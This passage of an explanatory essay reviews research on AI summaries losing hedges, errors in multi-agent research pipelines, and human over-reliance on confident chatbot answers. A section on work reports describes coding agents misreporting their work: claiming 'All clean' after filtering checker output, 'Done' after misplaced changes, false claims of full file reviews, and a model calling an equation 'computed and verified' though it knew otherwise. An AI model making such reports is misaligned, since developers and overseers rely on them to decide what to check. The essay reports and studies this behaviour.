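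Medical experts had summarised the same 100 full articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, so Peters and Chin-Yee could compare the models' summaries with human ones. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts'. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained a generalised conclusion, 4.85 times the odds would mean about 68% of the models' did, a little over twice as many. Experts writing for other experts are also a demanding comparison, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers have more reason to exaggerate.

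The coding is based on grammar, so it counts some harmless changes as overgeneralisations. In one published example, a summary changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding that linked bariatric surgery to fewer cancers. The coding also misses some harmful changes, because if an abstract already contained one generalised conclusion, as more than half of the 200 did, nothing the model broadened could count as an overgeneralisation.

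### When an omission does harm

A summary has to leave things out. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalising is legitimate, since readers want to know what a result means for them now and a plain statement is easier to follow. Showing that a model dropped a qualifier is therefore not enough to fault its summary. A reasonable test is whether the reader would decide differently with the qualifier restored.

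A healthy adult might well decide against buying the supplement after learning that the trial had studied only people with insomnia, and someone with insomnia might lose interest on learning that the gain was nine minutes. Knowing the city where the trial took place would change neither decision, and changing "was associated" to "is associated" would rarely affect a decision. The dulaglutide trial's length, 26 weeks, matters a good deal to a doctor planning years of treatment.

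As with epistemic integrity itself, the answer depends on who is reading. A model that writes for a known reader can guess what she needs, but nobody knows who will use a stored note next year, or for what. The test also requires someone who still has the original, because a reader of the slide doesn't know what to ask for. Most studies count changes in wording instead. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), for example, has a checklist for judging summaries, with items on whether a summary drops words such as "may" or "suggests", or turns a hypothesis into an established fact. Such checks find possible harm, but somebody still has to decide whether the change matters.

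In hospital notes, "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan, while "pneumonia" may lead straight to treatment. For *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 passages from hospital and pathology records and marked 9,184 places where a phrase such as "likely", "cannot exclude" or "no evidence of" qualifies a diagnosis or finding. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) then wrote handover summaries for clinicians.

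With a plain request, the summaries included 50% to 55% of the findings. Of those, 43% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, and 38% to 42% became definite statements. Multiplying the two rates shows that just under a quarter of all findings were included with their original certainty. Explicitly asking for hedged statements to stay hedged raised that share to between a third and about two fifths. Summaries for patients did worse than those for clinicians, although patients are less able to notice the change.

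These figures cover plain negations such as "no" or "denies" as well as hedges. Negations, which the researchers treat as one end of the scale, make up more than a third of the marked phrases. The researchers used software to pick out the phrases, and two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged it right 82% of the time. Leaving out a finding may be sensible in a short handover, so the definite statements are more worrying than the omissions.

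### Do newer models keep the hedges?

Nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's study with models from 2026. The closest work, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), looked at certainty instead of scope. Models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each rewrite or its original sounded more certain, without knowing which was which. Its judgments agreed with the consensus of 129 human annotators better than the average annotator's did, though the annotators often disagreed with one another.

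The table shows how often three of the larger models changed the certainty of a sentence. The "less certain" figures are the published totals minus the published increases.

| Model | News version of a finding: more certain | Less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

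The radiology results fit the general bias towards certainty that Belem and colleagues emphasise, but GPT-5.4 made scientific findings sound weaker twice as often as it made them sound stronger. Larger models did not reliably do better, since GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of more sentences than GPT-5.4-mini in both tasks. Journalists had changed the certainty of about 24% of the same findings in their own articles, a smaller share than any of the models, though they had written under different conditions.

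Asking models to be careful worked better here than it had for Peters and Chin-Yee. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and leave the certainty unchanged. Averaged over five mostly smaller models, the share of altered sentences in the news task fell from 64% to 42%, and increases in certainty no longer clearly outnumbered decreases. Prompts may work better when they name what the model should preserve, as this one and the one for the hospital notes did, than when they ask for accuracy in general. This is only a guess, because the studies used different models and measures.

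Models can also extract evidence accurately if someone asks for it piece by piece. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered set questions about papers on microbes and cancer. Reviewers found no invented or distorted information in 75 answers from each model, though with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 4%. But both models left out information that experts had included.

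### Five handovers

Suppose that each time someone summarises or rewrites a text, a given qualifier has an 80% chance of surviving. After five handovers the chance is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

So about a third of the qualifiers remain, although no step lost more than a fifth. The supplement finding needs at least three of them: the trial was small, its participants had insomnia, and nobody has repeated it. The probability that all three survive five handovers is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, and the probability that none survives is about 30%.

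This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that each loss is independent of the others. But shortening a claim to four words for a slide removes all its qualifiers at once. And a hedge that survives one rewrite may be of a kind that models tend to keep, which would make it more likely than average to survive the next.

Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared each version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite, and the rates then levelled off. For radiology sentences, increases in certainty kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. If each rewrite had affected a fifth of the remaining sentences, the figure after five would have been 67%. The actual figure may be lower partly because only half of the sentences were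 selected for containing a hedge.

Real handovers may lose more qualifiers than this experiment did, because a summary or slide has to be shorter than its source, while the models were paraphrasing single sentences and had no need to cut anything. They may also lose fewer, because people sometimes go back to the source and restore a qualifier, which the experiment did not allow.

### Where a research pipeline goes wrong

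Deep research systems make several such handovers before a user sees anything. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator, the agent in charge, assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three leading open-source systems on 20 research questions to find which agent introduces errors.

Their method checks each agent only against what that agent received. A language model takes a sentence from the agent's output and looks for passages in its input that support it. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, the sentence counts as a hallucination. If they do, the model checks whether the agent kept any citations they contained. To trace a faulty sentence in the final report, the software starts with the orchestrator and works backwards until it finds an agent that made a mistake.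 On 50 sentences that people also classified, the method's classifications matched theirs 76% of the time.

| System | Agent | Sentences or extracts with a mistake | Share of errors in final reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, extracts from one page | 4% | 0% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 71% | 15% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 31% | 85% |
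| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries of one page | 1% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 47% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, which writes the chapters | 62% | 47% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 17% | 53% |

Agents that condensed a single page made few mistakes, but those that combined several sources made many. In Nvidia's AI-Q, about 56% of the researcher's sentences contained something its input did not fully support. These hallucinations made up 79% of the researcher's mistakes. Weaker models may be part of the reason, because AI-Q uses a small model for the researcher and a leading one for the orchestrator. The third system, TrajectoryKit, uses a small model for everything, and its orchestrator made a mistake in 93% of sentences, often by attaching an invented statistic to a real source.

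The orchestrator's 85% share in AI-Q may include errors that began with the researcher. The search runs backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds, so if the orchestrator drops a citation, the method attributes the error to it even if the researcher made up the claim. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation faults, such as a missing source. Like the citation audits, the method cannot detect evidence that an agent left out.

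Two changes to AI-Q each raised the share of claims with supporting citations from about 65% to 70%. One removed a handover by giving the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. The other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. The test used 50 questions and the standard errors were three to four points, so the true gains could be smaller.

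### When an agent reports that it is done

Agents that write code or review documents hand over their work with an account of what they did. A developer who did not watch the agent relies on that account to decide what to check. If the agent writes "tested", the developer may not doubt the code even if nobody ran a test.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of cases, where users had challenged a claim and the agent had backed down, 69% of the claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output to show only that the check had run. A later check found a formatting error. Another agent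 reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but it had sent the changes to the wrong place. The tests were real, which made the report more convincing. Sorting out such a problem took a mean of 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time and a median of 5.6.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports results from *OverclaimBench*, in which twelve models were asked to review sets of files, all small enough to fit into the model's input. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files. The table shows the outcomes of 100 runs for each of four models.

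| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap unmentioned | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The researchers had planted defects in the files, which allows a rough version of the test for harmful omission. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 77%, but their users knew they had to look further. A reader deciding whether to ship a payments service would surely want to know that part of the code had not been read.

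Delegating parts of the review to subagents improved coverage but not disclosure. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate, the agents more often opened every file, yet 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete did not disclose that they were incomplete. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

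Developers have begun to measure this behaviour in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. *GPT-5.6 Sol Cheats the Test* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes a case from OpenAI's card in which the model changed a research draft to describe an equation as "computed and verified" although it knew this was untrue.

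Anthropic's 4.6% and the 39 false claims by the same model in OverclaimBench come from different tests, and neither is a general rate. Smyth and colleagues made their tasks long and scattered the evidence across many files because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly with Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. The 37% from real sessions covers a broader range of errors, including wrong counts and unproven explanations as well as false claims of success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined real sessions for false impressions of success and attempts to weaken review, and described such cases as rare but "non-negligible". Careless claims could be common even if seriously misleading ones are rare.

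Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with records of the work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and several of which vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

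False reports can also enter the notes that later agents start from. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent added four items to a list of six outstanding tasks, reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14, and wrote the wrong total into a file that recorded the state of the project. The user happened to ask how 6 had become 14, and the agent recounted and corrected the file to 10.

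## How people respond to confident answers, confidence labels and sources

The wrong total in the project file did little damage because the user looked at it and asked about it. An error usually does harm only after somebody accepts it. Researchers study how readily people accept errors by giving them answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and varying features such as the tone, the length of the explanation or a label beside the answer.

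### When an AI answer is on offer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit ignorance when a chatbot can answer for them. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline any question by writing "I don't know" or leaving the box blank. A tentative guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

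The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would tend to produce a made-up answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, participants could ask the live model each question. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so in the later experiments participants saw one of three wrong answers saved for each question. In the last experiment, the answer appeared whether or not participants asked for it.

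Each experiment also had a group without AI. In experiments 2 to 4, half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | | |
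| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unrequested advice (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, unrequested advice | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When AI was available, hardly anyone declined to answer. People also got fewer questions right, so some of them must have replaced an answer they knew, or could have worked out, with the AI's wrong one.

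People with AI were still more confident. In experiment 2, without payment, their confidence averaged 76 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 30 for people without AI. Participants also rated their confidence on questions they declined to answer, which lowers the average for people without AI, but only slightly. Even if people without AI had rated every declined question zero, their average on the questions they answered would have been about 36.

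Payment helped a little. Paid participants asked the AI less often (in experiment 3, 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3) and got more answers right. Few declined to answer, although under this rule it pays to answer only when one is more than 50% sure. In experiment 3, where a reminder of the rule accompanied each question, people without AI lost about half a cent per question on average. People with AI lost about six cents, because they got 16% right and 76% wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining. They found no sign of this in any of the three experiments, so payment and AI seem to act separately, with AI having a much larger effect.

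The last experiment most resembles a web search that puts an AI summary above the results. None of the participants chose to consult the AI, and the findings were much the same.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to this advice cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But participants did not know it was wrong, and someone used to chatbots that are usually right could reasonably expect a good answer about a film. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three were often right except on the hardest question. The experiments isolate deference to bad advice that people fail to recognise as bad. They do not estimate the harm from an accurate system, which might well have raised these scores. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether declining falls as far when the advice is usually right. They also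 used only one kind of question and did not record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had looked elsewhere.

### An assistant that is right half the time

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use, because its chatbot was sometimes right. Participants were given seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the page. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, and a short justification.

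People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, with 359 participants, those who consulted it followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who received more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool for part of a task while still thinking about the result.

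A third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right.

| Share of puzzles solved | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

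Payment and feedback together more than doubled how often people rejected a wrong answer from the chatbot, from 20% to 42%, but people still followed the wrong answer in most cases. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two incentives, and outside a laboratory people seldom get feedback within seconds. In the second experiment, some participants had a 30-second limit. They solved fewer puzzles with or without help, and their success depended just as much on whether the chatbot was right.

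The 80% figure probably overstates how much people surrendered, because the chatbot's wrong answer was one that people often reach without help. Participants without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Some of those who "followed" the chatbot may have reached 10 cents on their own and then seen the chatbot give the same answer. The drop in puzzles solved, from 46% to 32%, is a better measure of the harm. We also can't tell from the answers how much people thought before giving them.

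The same figures show when such an assistant is worth having. In the first experiment, access added 25.2 points when the chatbot was right and cost 14.3 points when it was wrong. If it is right in a share r of cases, the two effects cancel when

25.2 · r = 14.3 · (1 − r)

which gives r ≈ 0.36. On these puzzles people would gain from any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time, and they did gain slightly from this one, averaging 51% instead of 46%. For the people with payment and feedback, who did better alone, the break-even point is about 53%. The calculation assumes that people would rely on a better or worse chatbot to the same extent, which is doubtful. But it explains how people can accept far too many wrong answers and still come out ahead.

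They do better overall, but they don't know which of their answers are wrong. In the third experiment, people's confidence hardly differed between puzzles the chatbot got right and puzzles it got wrong. Across all puzzles, though, more confident answers were somewhat more likely to be correct.

### What readers learn from an explanation

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and a careful reader might hope to judge an answer by its explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They compared the model's confidence in an answer, computed from token probabilities, with participants' estimates of the probability that it was correct after reading the model's explanation. The main experiments had 301 participants in total and used multiple-choice exam questions or trivia.

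| Model | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models contained information about which answers were likely to be right, but their explanations conveyed very little of it. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues call the first problem the discrimination gap and the second the calibration gap.

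In a second set of experiments, the models wrote long and short explanations that opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version had only the opening phrase and the answer. Readers rated answers as most likely to be correct when the explanation was long, less likely when it was short, and least likely when there was none. The extra text did not help them spot errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, which is no real difference.

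Steyvers and colleagues suspect that readers judged the explanations by surface cues such as length. They also suggest that models write long explanations because developers train them on people's choices between responses, and people tend to choose longer, more detailed ones. The models in the study are old, so the same gaps may not hold for those of late 2026. Better models could write explanations that are more informative, or only more persuasive.

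A more recent experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), separates the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Participants first answered alone and got 37% right. After seeing the AI's answer, they got 50% right, with about the same confidence as before. Seeing an explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

The 50% figure is also a reason not to treat people as uniformly gullible. The researchers had told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. If that record held for these questions, many participants would have done better by following the AI more often. People made opposite mistakes on the film questions and in this task, so advice to "trust AI less" would correct only one of them.

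### Conversational tone and a button to check

A chatbot's conversational style also affects how much people believe it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask an assistant a health question. The assistant gave false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Participants who received the more conversational version found the information more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", their term for the rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and lack human judgment.

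The experiment also varied whether participants were warned about errors and whether they could check the answer. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had to press a button to check the answer before they could go on, others could use the same button or ignore it, and the rest had no way to check. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who pressed a button, not among those who just saw the icon. Nearly half of those who had the choice pressed it. This suggests that the standing notice on many chatbots that they can make mistakes may do little to lower trust, since readers don't have to do anything in response.

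However, all of the assistant's answers were false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, even if people would have doubted true answers just as much. People who pressed the optional button may also have been more suspicious to begin with, although that cannot explain an effect among those who had to press it.

### Labels, percentages and source icons

Product designers have tried to help readers by attaching a confidence level or a list of sources to each answer. The largest test of both is *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), which included interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151. All the participants were Americans who already used chatbots. Several of the researchers worked at Meta at the time.

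The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took 85% as the probability that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between these readings within one interview. A person who takes 85% to mean "verified" will check less than one who takes it to mean that roughly one such answer in seven is wrong.

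Most survey respondents (95%) said they check chatbots' answers some of the time. They most often look for more information online, read the sources the chatbot gives or see what other people have written. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it is. Because respondents were describing their own habits, they probably overstate their checking a little.

In the experiment, each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about a physics problem, snake plant care or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and the wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the right one. Some screenshots showed only the conversation. The others added a label in small text, the same label in a prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons with a sentence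 that expressed high or low confidence. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, whether or not the answer was right.

Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw some indication of confidence, a randomly assigned label of high confidence raised the average from 3.62 to 3.77. Whether the answer was correct made almost the same difference, with averages of 3.62 for wrong answers and 3.77 for right ones. Both effects are tiny. They did not interact significantly, so even labels that were always accurate would probably have separated right from wrong answers by only about 0.3 of a point.

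Differences between the designs were also small. Before participants knew whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot slightly more with a text label or source icons than with a percentage, but neither the label nor the icons made a significant difference compared with an answer that had no indicator. Participants saw only screenshots, so they could not open the sources to check the answer.

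The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct. Trust rose by about half a point for right answers and fell by 1.4 points for wrong ones, and the differences between designs disappeared. Trust fell further when a wrong answer had been shown with a sign of high confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge a system mainly by its accuracy, but this applies to people who find out how accurate it was. People who know a dose is wrong don't need a label to judge it, while a patient at home isn't told and has only a first impression to act on.

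The interviewees thought indicators were most important for questions about health, money and work. In the experiment, participants were more sceptical of the medical answers regardless of the indicator, but they were not noticeably better at telling a right dose from a wrong one. Participants gave their opinions of a single screenshot and had no decision to make, so the effects could be larger in real use, or smaller once people learn to ignore the labels.

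Sources that people can open have a better record. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their answers, and those who checked the sources got better at recognising when to rely on the AI. But other research that Warren and colleagues cite found that people often don't open the links. Displaying sources therefore makes an answer more believable to everyone, but only the few who read them can use them to check it. Since cited pages often fail to support the claims attached to them, readers who trust an answer because it has sources, without opening them, can end up worse off.

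### Words or numbers

A chatbot can express doubt in words, such as "probably", or as a number, such as "70%". On average, people agree quite well about which words express more certainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) draws on a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues that gives average values for 35 expressions, which rise roughly in a straight line from "impossible" to "definite". Readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues also interpreted the three opening phrases in the intended order.

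People differ substantially around these averages in how much doubt they read into the same hedge, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out. Suppose one reader takes "likely" to mean 55% and another takes it to mean 85%. If the model uses the word when it is 70% sure, the average interpretation is correct, but each reader is off by 15 points. Choosing a different word can't correct both errors, because they are in opposite directions.

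A number removes that disagreement, but the people Warren and colleagues interviewed still disagreed about what the number was a percentage of. Most of them preferred percentages, which seemed more exact. In the experiment, percentages produced the lowest initial trust. Half of the answers were wrong, so the lower trust doesn't show that percentages work badly. People may also see "30%" as worse than "low".

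The choice between percentages and phrases also depends on how finely the model can distinguish levels of confidence. A percentage suggests a precision that few models can support, and the hedges models choose express only a few coarse levels of confidence. Using three phrases with fixed meanings, explained once to the reader, might therefore lose very little information. If percentages are used, a short statement of what they measure would help. Warren and colleagues recommend such explanations but did not test them.

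### Whether showing doubt improves decisions

Confidence displays can help people judge how far to trust an answer without improving their decisions, and most of the disappointment with these displays comes from expecting better-judged trust to lead to better decisions. Suppose a person working alone would be right 35% of the time on a four-option multiple-choice question, and a model suggests an answer with an accurate confidence label of 50%. The person now knows much better how far to trust the answer, but should still choose it because their own guess is less likely to be right. The label changes the decision only when the model's confidence is below 35%.

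To simulate a chatbot that hedges honestly, Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording of the explanation happened to match the model's confidence. Readers' estimates of how likely each answer was to be right became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. But the answers they chose were no more accurate, because they could recognise a doubtful answer without having a better one to replace it. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answers to the same questions were right in 39%.

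Earlier work reached similar results. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a finding that displaying confidence helps people calibrate their trust but is not enough to improve joint decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

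Knowing that an answer is only 50% likely to be right should help people more when they can decline to answer, look the answer up or ask an expert than when they can only guess. Under the payment rule in the film experiments, participants who left a question blank because the answer was accurately labeled "10% sure" would have saved an average of eight cents. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test such a warning, so nobody knows how many people would have heeded it.

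In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions with answers from a small OpenAI model, four right and four wrong. Participants could search the web or open links before answering. One group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, the third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and the fourth saw uncertain words shaded red.

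None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The single score and the diagram did not, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. This shading is based on token probabilities, so a false claim in ordinary phrasing can appear unshaded. The researchers also kept scores that were overconfident on wrong answers, because current methods often produce them. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the displays developers could add today, but it provides only weak evidence about the effects of accurate ones.

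According to Villavicencio and colleagues, earlier research found that the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model when it was wrong, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. However, Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Showing uncertainty helps only if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Many studies report only average trust, which doesn't show whether this happened.

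Confidence is an equally poor measure of decision quality. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants felt less sure of their decisions when they were shown a forecast's uncertainty. But their confidence had no significant relation to how well they performed, so its drop is not evidence that showing uncertainty made their decisions worse.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes research showing that people can make more accurate decisions when an AI seems more confident than it is, which is the hardest result to reconcile with honest confidence displays. The result is plausible where people rely too little on a good system, as in the experiment where they scored 50% when working with an AI that was right 76% of the time. But the benefit holds only where the system is more accurate than its users, and exaggerated confidence hides the cases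 where it isn't. For example, a healthy adult who reads that a supplement "improves sleep" needs to know that the system is no more reliable than she is on this question.

Showing doubt is therefore most justified when the doubt is accurate and the reader understands the scale and can do something useful next. Even then, showing doubt can discourage the checking it should prompt. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw the diagram of the argument searched the web and opened links less than people who saw no uncertainty. They seem to have examined the AI's account of its own weak points instead of checking the answer.

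## How unchecked reliance weakens error detection

Most of the experiments in the previous section lasted minutes. People who use a system for months form an impression of how often it goes wrong, and that impression depends on how often they check.

Calibration debt is the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence warrants. It describes people's behaviour, not the model's confidence scores. User satisfaction is not evidence that reliance is warranted, because people who never notice errors would be just as satisfied with a worse system. According to Kasneci and Kasneci, the gap grows when fluency, speed and convenience replace checking. Severe failures may be too rare to close it, so an organisation may first learn of the gap from a case that does real damage.

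### The checking loop

Good experiences with a system lead people to check it less. They then find fewer of its errors, so it looks more reliable even if it hasn't changed, which gives them a reason to check even less.

Take an invented hospital pharmacy that asks a chatbot 1,000 questions a month and gets 50 wrong answers. The staff check 20% of the answers, picked at random, and notice 80% of the errors in the ones they check. The number they find is

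1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 8

and the other 42 get through. After some quiet months they check only 5%. Now they find 2 errors and miss 48. Anyone who keeps a list of known errors will see it grow by 2 a month instead of 8, so the chatbot appears four times as reliable. Then the supplier releases a better model, which gives 20 wrong answers a month.

| | Wrong answers | Answers checked | Errors found | Errors missed | Share caught |
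|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 20% checked | 50 | 200 | 8 | 42 | 16% |
| Original model, 5% checked | 50 | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% |
| Better model, 5% checked | 20 | 50 | 0.8 | 19.2 | 4% |
| Better model, 20% checked | 20 | 200 | 3.2 | 16.8 | 16% |

Patients are safer with the better model and few checks than they were at the start, because about 19 errors get through instead of 42. But the staff now catch 4% of errors instead of 16%, which makes it harder to notice if the model gets worse. If a faulty update brought the number of wrong answers back to 50, staff who check 5% would find 2 errors a month on average instead of 0.8. In about four months out of ten they would find one or none, so they could easily miss the change. Staff who check 20% would see the count rise from about 3 to 8.

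Rare but dangerous errors are an even worse problem. If they are no easier to spot than other errors, staff who catch 4% of errors will miss an average of 24 dangerous ones before they catch the first.

The pharmacy could avoid part of the illusion by dividing the errors it finds by the checks it makes. Eight in 200 and 2 in 50 are both 4%. But this works only if the staff choose answers at random, and people usually check the ones that look odd. Fifty checks are also too few for a steady estimate. Even with the original model, staff would find no errors in about one month in eight.

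A small misjudgement of an AI's reliability may change how people work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides how to use an AI based on how often they believe it succeeds. In one example, the worker believes the success rate is 70% when it is really 65%, which can be enough to produce over-reliance. A worker who underestimates the AI does more by hand and loses some of the benefit.

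Nobody seems to have followed a team long enough to observe the whole loop, measuring both the team's checking and its audited error rate. Kasneci and Kasneci illustrate the loop with a schematic curve and list such long-term studies as future research. The evidence so far concerns separate parts of the loop.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, but it also affects routine medicine. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, mentions a study of electrocardiograms that computers misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners.

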